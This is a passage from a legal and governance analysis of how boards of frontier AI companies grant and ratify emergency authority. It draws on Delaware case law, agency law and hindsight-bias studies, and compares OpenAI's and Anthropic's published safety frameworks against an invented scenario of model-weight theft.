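The duty is easier to meet than it may sound. The lawyer Cydney Posner explains that courts treat a bad decision differently from a failure to consider a problem at all. The business judgement rule protects directors who used a rational process and considered the information reasonably available, even when their decision looks stupid in hindsight. To prove a failure of oversight, a shareholder has to show bad faith, such as an "utter failure" to try to set up a reasonable reporting system. Directors can also breach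 the duty by knowingly ignoring warnings that such a system produces.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what such a failure can look like. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for management to report on food safety, and that warnings that reached managers did not reach the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed and called food safety "mission critical", since a company that sells only ice cream depends on customers being able to eat it safely.

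Control of its models is plausibly just as central to a frontier AI company. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business risks. In 2009, for example, they dismissed most of a case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. They take oversight of legal compliance more seriously. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act turn some AI safety failures into legal compliance problems, which makes a claim like the one in *Marchand* easier to bring.

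In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty of oversight too, in a case against the head of human resources at McDonald's, who had allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment at the company. The duty usually covers an officer's own area of responsibility and includes reporting serious warnings upwards. In the invented case, a head of security who knew about the copying and deliberately did not tell the chief executive or the board could be personally liable.

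A board does not breach this duty just by declining to grant emergency authority. If directors discuss the question, decide to approve every shutdown themselves, and arrange to be on call, that may be a poor decision, but it is a business judgement. A board that has never asked how anyone would stop a theft at night is more exposed to liability, especially if delay caused harm in an earlier incident. Even then, one gap in its planning would probably not amount to bad faith.

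Granting the authority without requiring a report seems riskier, because the directors would then have someone else handling the company's most serious events and no reliable way to hear about them. Blue Bell's board allegedly had the same weakness. The duty to notify the directors therefore matters more legally than its usual place near the end of a policy suggests.

Directors have more freedom in how they respond to a problem once they know about it. In a later Delaware case against McDonald's directors, shareholders complained that the board had dismissed the chief executive without cause after an inadequate investigation. The judge noted that the business judgement rule protects such a choice even if the facts might justify dismissal for cause. A board that learns of a badly handled emergency shutdown can likewise reprimand the executive or do nothing, provided it decides in good faith.

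### When safety costs revenue

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated benefit for people other than its shareholders. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

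Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so helps shareholders financially. This limit often makes little difference in an emergency, because halting a cluster to stop a theft protects the company's most valuable asset, and withdrawing a dangerous model may prevent lawsuits. Public benefit status matters more when the danger falls mainly on outsiders, or when a pause lasts too long to plausibly benefit shareholders.

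The first substantial ruling on these directors' duties in a change of control came in July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a dispute over MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for their education. MPower was short of cash and agreed to a rescue that let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, down from $15.50 in its last funding round. The lenders' stake could rise from about 25% to about 85%.

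Shareholders argued that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the directors did not have the duty to get the best price that they would have had in a conventional company. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duties when they make a balancing decision if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested. They criticised only the search for money and did not allege that the directors were uninformed about the other interests.

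A board that gave up weeks of revenue to investigate a model's behaviour would have a good defence under the same rule. An executive acting alone is less clearly covered, because the rule refers to directors' decisions. A chief executive who halts a cluster as an officer may not be covered, even with a seat on the board. The board can narrow this gap by weighing all three interests in advance and deciding that certain risks justify a halt despite the lost revenue. The executive would then be carrying out a decision the directors had already made.

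Members of the public cannot sue the directors for undervaluing their safety. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth when that is less. The same protection covers an informed, disinterested board that weighs the danger and decides to keep a model online.

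## What does ratification do, and what can it not repair?

The directors in the invented case meet at 20:00 on Saturday. The chief executive halted the cluster at 02:00, as the board's grant of emergency authority allowed. Suppose that an hour later the executive also signed a $5 million contract with a forensics firm, although the grant caps spending at $2 million. The firm had a copy of the grant and knew the contract needed board approval. The halt was the company's act from the moment it happened, but the contract binds the company only if the directors ratify it.

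### How a company adopts an unauthorised act

Ratification comes from the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. Here the company is the principal and the executive is its agent. If the board ratifies the contract, the contract binds the company from 03:00.

DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes the rules as a trade-off between ensuring that the principal really consented and protecting the outsider who dealt with the agent from being unfairly harmed by a decision made afterwards. DeMott was the reporter, or lead drafter, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law.

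Only the principal can ratify, and for a company that generally means whoever could have authorised the act. Under the California Civil Code, a ratification must normally take the same form that the original authorisation would have. If only the board could approve a $5 million contract, a thank-you email from the chair does not ratify it. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled most of Facebook's votes, spoke approvingly of its directors' pay plan. According to Potter Anderson's *Espinoza v. Zuckerberg* (2015), a Delaware judge held that this did not ratify the disputed pay. His statement did not mention the year in question or give final approval to anything.

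The directors must also know the material facts and approve something specific. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so, but the court would not assume this because nothing the client signed had indicated it. A board motion to endorse "everything management did this weekend" would be open to the same objection.

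Directors can also ratify without voting. A court may infer consent if the directors know what happened and keep the benefit, for example by using the forensics firm's findings for a month without objecting. In the United States, a ratification can take effect even if the board never tells the executive or the firm, so the minutes need to record what the directors decided.

The board generally has to ratify the whole transaction or none of it, so it cannot keep the investigators' work and reject their price. If the executive misdescribed the intrusion to get a lower price, a board that ratifies the contract also accepts the legal consequences of that misdescription.

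Until the board decides, it can wait to see whether the investigators find anything before agreeing to pay them. American law protects the investigators' firm by letting it withdraw before the board ratifies. If the firm withdraws at noon, the directors cannot revive the contract at 20:00. Under English law they could, because ratification there applies retroactively, even after a withdrawal. German law lets the firm demand an answer and treats two weeks' silence as a refusal.

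Ratification also comes too late if it would unfairly damage rights that outsiders have acquired in the meantime. Suppose the executive had sold spare chips without authority at 03:00, and another officer with authority had sold the same chips to someone else at 09:00. The board could not take the chips from the second buyer by ratifying the first sale.

Ratification usually releases the executive from the company's claims over the unauthorised act. DeMott notes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. If an agent lends the company's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the company can claim in the bankruptcy and still pursue the agent. A board that keeps the forensics contract because cancelling it would leave a thief in the systems may also keep its claim against the executive. If the board ratifies simply because it likes the contract, it probably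 gives up that claim.

### Authority and loyalty are separate problems

A vote to ratify supplies missing authority, but it does not establish that the person who acted was loyal or careful. Allen (1997), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, considered both issues in *Lewis v. Vogelstein*. Mattel had adopted a plan that gave its directors share options, and its shareholders had approved the plan. The plan was valid without shareholder approval, but the directors wanted that approval because they were paying themselves and would otherwise have had to prove that the plan was fair.

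Allen held that if informed, uncoerced and disinterested shareholders approved the plan, a challenger could argue only that it wasted the company's assets. Waste means an exchange so lopsided that no reasonable person would make it. He still let the waste claim proceed, because a one-time grant of options on 15,000 shares to each director was unusual enough to need evidence.

The shareholder who sued also said that the company should have disclosed the options' estimated value, allegedly up to $180,000 per director. Allen disagreed, holding that the directors had to disclose the plan's terms and any material facts they knew, but not an estimate that might well be unreliable. By analogy, an executive seeking ratification probably would not have to estimate the chance that a thief copied the whole model, but would have to hand over a log showing that the copying had stopped before the halt.

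The analogy to agency law has limits. The judge in the Facebook case warned against reading Allen's opinion as bringing all of agency law into company law, and Allen stressed that thousands of shareholders cannot consent in the way one person can. A board reviewing its own chief executive is closer to the one-person case, since a few directors can question the executive before they vote.

### Repairing the board's own mistakes

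Sometimes the board's decision is itself defective. Suppose only one of five directors answers the phone at 03:00 and approves issuing new shares to an investor who has offered emergency cash. The decision is invalid because there was no quorum. Before April 2014, Delaware courts treated many such acts as void, so no later vote could validate them.

Section 204, the Delaware Code's *Ratification of defective corporate acts and stock* (2024), now provides a repair procedure:

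1. The board passes a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what was wrong with its authorisation, and approves its ratification. If the act was a share issue, the resolution also gives the number, type and date of the shares.
2. The directors follow the quorum and voting rules for that kind of act. If stricter rules applied when the act took place, they follow those.
3. Shareholders also vote if the act needed their approval, either originally or at the time of ratification. They must have at least 20 days' notice of the meeting.
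4. If the act would have required a filing with the state, the company may have to file a certificate of validation.
5. The company notifies its shareholders, including those who held shares at the time of the act. A listed company can often do this through a public filing.
6. The act then counts as valid from its original date. Anyone who wants to contest it generally has 120 days.

Section 204 works only if the company has a valid board. Section 205, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the company, a director or a shareholder go to the Court of Chancery instead. Anyone else who claims that a ratification has substantially harmed them can also go to the court. The court can validate the act, refuse to, or attach conditions. It may consider whether the people involved believed they were following the rules, whether the company has since treated the act as valid, and who would be hurt either way.

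In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), George Farley was the only director left on a three-seat board. He issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster held that both acts were invalid for lack of a quorum. But the court could still validate them, because the company had the power to issue shares and pay its officers, and Farley had merely failed to authorise the acts properly. Whether the court should validate them was a matter for trial.

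These sections cannot create a decision that nobody tried to make. If the directors wish on Monday that they had approved the share issue on Saturday, they can approve it on Monday, but they cannot backdate the approval. The procedure also does not excuse misconduct. According to the bill's official synopsis (State of Delaware, 2013), section 204 repairs an act's technical validity but does not change the directors' duties. Under ordinary agency law, the synopsis adds, a board can still adopt an officer's unauthorised act. The forensics contract therefore needs only a properly informed board vote, while the 03:00 share issue needs section 204 or 205.

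A deliberate refusal of consent is harder to repair by ratification than an oversight. In 2009 View, a maker of electronically tinted windows, needed its founder, Paul Nguyen, to consent to a round of financing. He consented in a settlement that he could cancel within seven days, and then cancelled it. View had already closed the financing, and it went on to raise about $500 million more in later rounds. In 2015 an arbitrator ruled that the first round was void, which undermined the validity of the later ones. View's investors then converted their shares so that Nguyen no longer had a veto, and the company ratified all the rounds.

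Slights (2017), in *Nguyen v. View, Inc*, refused to accept this. He held that Section 204 was for failures to get approval, whereas Nguyen had refused to give it. Delaware's legislature amended the section the next year. According to Morris Nichols' *Analysis of the 2018 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2018), a refusal no longer prevents ratification, but the court can still set the ratification aside because of the refusal. An executive whose grant of authority requires a director's agreement, and who acts after that director refuses, should not count on a later vote to validate the act.

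### Acts within the grant

An act within a valid advance grant binds the company without ratification. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told them, that the principal wants them to act. The board's resolution gives the executive grounds for that belief, so when the executive halts the cluster at 02:00, the halt is already the company's act.

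That authority ends before the time window does if the executive should conclude from the circumstances that the board would no longer agree. If staff establish at 04:00 that the alarm was false, the executive cannot rely on the grant to keep the cluster off until the evening.

So when a grant says that the board will "ratify" emergency actions, in practice the vote usually decides whether the action continues and records whether the directors accept responsibility for it. A vote against the halt works like an instruction to restart, and it takes effect when the executive learns of it. It does not make the previous 18 hours of shutdown unauthorised.

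A board can write a stricter clause, like Grossmont's rule that an unratified act is void. A private company that copied this wording could unpleasantly surprise its suppliers, and the wording might not work against them. If something the company said or did leads a supplier to reasonably believe that an executive has authority, the supplier can generally hold the company to the deal. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and an internal limit that the supplier has never seen does not remove it.

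### If the board refuses

If the directors refuse to ratify the $5 million contract, the company does not owe the forensics firm the contract price, because the firm knew about the cap and so cannot plead apparent authority. The firm may still have a claim for the value of any useful work it has already done. Laster allowed Farley to pursue a similar claim for his services even though the salary he had awarded himself was invalid. If the contract had been for $1 million, within the cap, the board's disapproval would not affect the firm's rights, and the company could end the contract only as the contract allowed.

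The executive's personal liability also depends on the cap. An agent who exceeds their authority, even by honest mistake, breaches a duty to the principal, so the company could try to recover its losses from the executive. An executive who stayed within the grant has not breached that duty, though the board may still dismiss them for poor judgement.

Refusing to ratify is a much weaker remedy when nobody can undo the act. Suppose the chief executive publishes a model's weights at 03:00, believing that outside defenders need them to counter a stolen copy. By 20:00 thousands of people may have downloaded the files. The directors can take down the page, forbid further releases and dismiss the executive. They could also argue that the company never validly licensed the weights, which may deter law-abiding businesses from using them. None of this retrieves a copy from someone who intends to misuse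 it, so a board that wants to control such a release has to do so beforehand.

Ratifying can also be a mistake. In American courts, people injured by an agent's wrongdoing often use ratification to make the principal pay damages, sometimes punitive ones. If the executive had ordered staff to break into the suspected thief's servers, a board vote thanking the executive could increase the company's liability.

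### How well directors judge after the event

By the time the directors vote, they usually know something about how the emergency turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of such knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Other participants read matching evidence but learned that a flood had occurred, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group got a version designed to counteract hindsight, but it made no significant difference.

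Professional judges also show hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Judges who learned how an appeal had ended were more likely to say that outcome had been the most predictable.

Outcome bias is the slightly different tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the reviewer knows what the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments with students. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated such decisions more highly when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the odds were the same. Those the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

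A board with these biases would be too hard on an executive who halted the cluster over a false alarm, and too easy on one who ignored the trigger and got lucky. Executives who expect this may hesitate to order a halt. Allen similarly thought that courts were poorly suited to judging, after the event, how much risk a business should have taken, and that boards would become too cautious if courts tried.

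The opposite worry is that directors approve whatever someone has already done. Reversing an action can be expensive, and refusing to ratify may look like disloyalty in a crisis. View's financing is an extreme example of this pressure. Slights recognised that his ruling might be devastating for the company, and the legislature changed the statute within about a year. An executive can also create the pressure on purpose. Allen observed that an agent may ordinarily threaten to resign unless the principal ratifies a deal, but that this is arguably coercion if the agent has arranged for the principal to be especially vulnerable at that moment. It would plausibly be coercion if a chief executive kept everyone else from learning how to stop the copying, then made that threat while it was still under way.

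One way to address both worries is to record the decision as it is made and hold two separate votes on it later. At 02:00 someone writes down what the monitoring showed, what the executive thought was happening, and which alternatives the executive rejected. The directors later vote on whether the decision was reasonable given that record, and vote separately on what to do about its results. Separating the votes lets them reverse a sensible decision without blaming anyone. It also lets them record that a decision was bad even if they leave it in place.

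This should help, but the experiments suggest that a record is not enough. Baron and Hershey's students had all the information the doctor had, and the outcome still swayed them. The directors could therefore vote on the decision on Saturday evening, before the investigators report whether the alarm was real, or ask an outside reviewer to assess the record without knowing the answer. None of these experiments involved a board or tested separate votes, so the size of the benefit is a guess. A vote that early would also have to be provisional, because the directors might not yet know enough to ratify any act that needs it.

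## What do AI companies' published rules say about emergencies?

To judge the chief executive's actions, the directors in the invented case will want to know what rules the company had already set. Frontier AI companies publish some of these rules in safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework. Most of the rules concern planned decisions, such as whether to release a finished model, and far fewer cover decisions that cannot wait for a meeting.

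OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reached version 2 that April, sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's main document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

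| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must agree | Nobody | Nobody, unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose; then the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| When the board learns | No deadline, but a board committee can require reports | "Promptly" after the two executives approve a Risk Report |
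| What the board can reverse | Any decision under the Preparedness Framework, "where necessary" | No rule in the policy |
| Spending cap | None | None |
| Time window | None | None |
| Ratification deadline | None | None |

### Who decides, and who must agree

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive or designee makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or designee appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delay.

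This rule is sensible for restrictive actions, since an executive who needs to halt a cluster should not have to consult a committee first. But the same wording also covers expansive actions, so the chief executive could approve a release before the group had given its advice.

The framework's only emergency procedure is a clause headed "Fast-track". If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with the chief executive or designee on any immediate reaction. The clause sets no time limit, lists no permitted actions and does not mention the board. Since the chief executive could already act without the group, the clause mainly speeds up the group's advice. That could still be useful, because in July 2026 failure to recognise the problem held OpenAI's staff back more than lack of permission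 to act.

The clause also has a high threshold. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. OpenAI also has an internal incident plan with its own definitions, written for operational decisions. In the invented case, nobody could show at 02:00 that the copied weights were likely to lead to thousands of deaths. A cautious executive might conclude that the fast-track clause did not apply and turn to the incident plan.

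Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to make the final decisions on each Risk Report and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. A Risk Report assesses the dangers of the company's models. Requiring both people to decide resembles dual approval, although both work for the company and the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

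It is unclear whether the arrangement covers an emergency halt. The two executives give their approval as part of producing Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate, without naming anyone who may order a pause.

The exception in the table concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add relatively little danger given the dangers other developers' systems already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

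A chief executive who published a model's weights because a thief already had a copy would be using much the same reasoning. The exception therefore requires more agreement for one kind of expansive action than for a pause, which seems right. It has no faster version, so an executive who wanted to use it on a Saturday night would have to wait for both bodies to agree.

### When the directors find out

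Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger safeguards before the company could deploy a dangerous enough model or train it further. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the safeguards were good enough, they had to tell the board and the trust before proceeding, which gave the directors at least a brief opportunity to object. Under the 2026 version, the company notifies the directors after approval, and nothing in the policy requires it to wait until they have received the notice.

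Neither version clearly requires the executives to tell the board about a halt at 02:00. Under the current policy, Anthropic must promptly notify the board of a confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk. The copying in the invented case might reveal such a breach, but a skilled thief might equally have got past safeguards that met every requirement. Halting the cluster would not itself be a breach.

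Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports. The framework sets no deadline for executives to tell the committee about an emergency, so its power to require reports is useful only once it knows about the emergency. OpenAI's public description of its incident plan mentions procedures for notifying "appropriate internal teams" but does not mention directors.

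For a Delaware company, this is a weak point in the published rules. The *Marchand* case showed that a board can get into legal trouble if it has no regular way to hear about the company's central risk. Both companies may well have stricter reporting rules that they haven't published.

### What the directors can undo

Under OpenAI's rules, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action where necessary. There is no deadline for this, so an executive's decision stands until the board considers it. Under an emergency grant of authority with a time limit, by contrast, the executive's action would lapse if the board did nothing.

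It is harder to tell which board holds this power, which an executive who had just halted a cluster would need to know. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before OpenAI restructured that October. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the same kinds of risk. The Frontier Governance Framework still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases.

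The restructuring could not go ahead until the attorneys general of Delaware and California were satisfied, and the terms they obtained strengthened the committee. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This is a strong check on a hurried launch, but it is less clear whether the committee's power would extend to an internal test or a training run, which is where the July 2026 emergency began.

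Anthropic's policy has less need for a reversal clause because Delaware law already leaves its board in control of the executives. It matters more who sits on that board and how it votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board of seven seats just before the company's share sale. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of preferred shares elected one director, and the trust was responsible for filling the other four seats, one of which was vacant.

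The chief executive could break tied votes. With six directors in office, a vote on whether to restart a cluster could have split three to three, and the chief executive who had halted it would then have decided the outcome. This rule may have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again for the share sale. The risk of such a tie is still a reason for an emergency resolution to cover tied votes.

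The share prospectus sets conditions on the co-founders' controlling share, which lets them choose the directors the trust does not choose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the co-founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the entity that holds it for 90 days. The trust's own special share has no expiry date.

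The trust's control over the company is conditional, however. Employees other than the co-founders receive shares that vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it may choose not to have a majority of independent directors.

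These powers cover who governs Anthropic and work too slowly to affect what happens overnight. The trust can replace directors who keep backing a bad decision, but the policy does not let it order a halt or a restart.

As of 2023, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that might materially affect the business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). That right might not apply when a chief executive acts alone under emergency authority, because this is not a board action. If Anthropic's board wants the trustees to hear about an emergency at the same time as the directors, the safest course is to write that requirement into the grant of emergency authority.

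### Thresholds that require a halt

Some frameworks commit a company to stop if a model becomes dangerous enough. That commitment is the closest they come to the kind of trigger used in a grant of emergency authority.

OpenAI defines a "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI's capacity to improve itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If a model reaches a Critical level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule has a trigger, a required action and a condition for ending the halt. But OpenAI detects the trigger mainly through planned tests, and the rule doesn't address theft, which could happen to a model well below the Critical level.

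Anthropic's earlier policy had more of these commitments. If a model needed safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. They would share their plan with the board and the trust. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.

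The 2025 policy did not name who would decide to delete. The directors probably should have specified this, because the board could never reverse a deletion.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, commits Anthropic to delay only in particular competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

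When a published rule requires an executive to halt a training run, the executive is carrying out a decision the board has already approved. Under a general freedom to pause, the executive has to defend the halt as a personal judgement, and would have more reason to hesitate if the halt was expensive. Anthropic's concern about losing ground to less careful rivals during a long pause does not apply to a short emergency halt, so the board could restore a firm trigger for emergencies without returning to the old policy.

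### Incident plans and rehearsals

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to document and test its procedures for pausing training, restricting internal access to models, and responding to weaknesses in models already in use. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

It also gave a rough measure of speed. If someone told Anthropic about a weakness that could enable catastrophic harm, the company would fix or reduce it promptly, for example within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. This deadline is unusual because it gets shorter as the danger gets closer. It would be hard to apply in the invented case, where nobody knows how much of the model the thief has already copied, but the executive would at least have to estimate how long the company has.

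The 2025 version no longer had that measure, but it had a section called "Readiness", under which Anthropic would write procedures for pausing training, for a security incident involving model weights, and for severe flaws in released models. It would also run exercises to make sure it was prepared. The security incident is very close to the invented case.

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no such section. The lists of changes for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention its removal, so the February 2026 rewrite very probably removed it. The promise may have moved to another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. According to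 the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents.

OpenAI has moved away from rehearsals too. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year to practise responding to fast-moving emergencies. The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority. OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's safeguards to find weaknesses, and to assessing how well those safeguards work.

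Red-teaming is valuable for showing whether a safeguard stops an attack, but it usually can't show whether the person on call knows whom to wake or believes they are allowed to stop an expensive run. On 27 June 2026, the on-call staff advised that a suspicious test could continue. Drills are meant to improve this sort of judgement, though nobody can say whether one would have changed their advice.

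OpenAI has a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its Frontier Governance Framework describes but does not reproduce. OpenAI can learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams investigate and, if necessary, act to contain it. Afterwards, OpenAI may carry out a retrospective "if needed".

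That outline covers detection and containment sensibly, and its range of sources is a strength because the first useful warning has often come from outside. But it leaves out who may halt which activities, and it lets the company decide whether a particular emergency deserves a review. A board that wants a review after every use of emergency authority by executives would have to require it itself.

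### Loosening the rules in a crisis

Emergencies can also tempt a company to relax its safeguards. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its own restrictions if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case to the public as far as possible.

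This was a true emergency clause for expansive action, with a trigger, a duty to consult and a kind of notice. It appeared under the policy's update procedure, which required board approval, so the chief executive probably could not have used it alone. It had no time window, and Anthropic did not say when the restrictions would return. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version kept the clause in that form.

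Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the corresponding safeguards it requires. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions do not require anyone beyond the usual decision-maker to agree, whereas Anthropic would need the approval of its board and trust if it based a decision to go ahead largely on a comparison with another developer.

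Anthropic's rules contain smaller waivers that are easier to overlook. Each of its Risk Reports describes the protections the company has in place. The company must then either keep to those protections or track and report any noteworthy departure, generally in the next report. It must also make a strong effort to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this requirement does not apply to temporary changes.

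Suppose an executive switches off a monitoring tool at 03:00 because it is slowing the response to the theft. Under this policy alone, the directors might first read about it in a Risk Report up to six months later. Most such waivers would be harmless, but the rest would be expansive actions that the board could not reverse in time.

The Risk Reports provide some after-the-fact review. When Anthropic begins using a sufficiently risky model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still seems reasonable in light of noteworthy new information. This is a good practice, but judging a past decision with new information is prone to the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski measured. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also approve the report, and they may have made the decision it reviews.

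Since April 2026 the trust has been able to seek a more independent assessment by requesting an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. In a full external review, the company aims to share the report with the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. The review could fairly assess an emergency decision if the decision appears in a Risk Report, but it would come much too late to affect whether the cluster restarts on Saturday evening.

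### The training delay of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic made a decision that was restrictive and expensive but not urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out the chief executive's views on how AI development should proceed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

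The main purposes of the delay were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Many boards would reserve a decision of that size for themselves. Mitie's list of reserved matters, for example, would very probably cover it. The passage attributes the decision only to "we" and does not mention the board or the trust, so readers cannot tell whether the directors approved the delay, heard about it in advance, or learned of it afterwards. It also gives a minimum length for the delay without naming who will decide that security and alignment have improved enough to begin.

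Anthropic's board may have debated the delay at length. It had time to, since nothing was going wrong, and it could easily have held a special meeting. The announcement is therefore weak evidence about emergency authority in either direction. It does show that outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic divides such decisions between its executives and directors, even when the company publicly explains its reasons.

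### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

By late 2025, the other five large developers on METR's list had all published frameworks. Those from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mainly covered what would happen if a test showed that a model had a dangerous ability.

The companies' rules differed somewhat in who made decisions. Google DeepMind relied on internal governance bodies, such as councils of senior staff responsible for safety. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision on deploying a model. At Amazon, senior leadership decided on releases. Meta also left release decisions to senior decision-makers, and committed to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce.

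All of these arrangements leave the decision to management. That is normal for companies of their size, whose boards oversee many businesses besides AI. In an emergency, the directors would therefore have to rely on their ordinary powers, such as calling a special meeting, which Alphabet's rules allow at 24 hours' notice.

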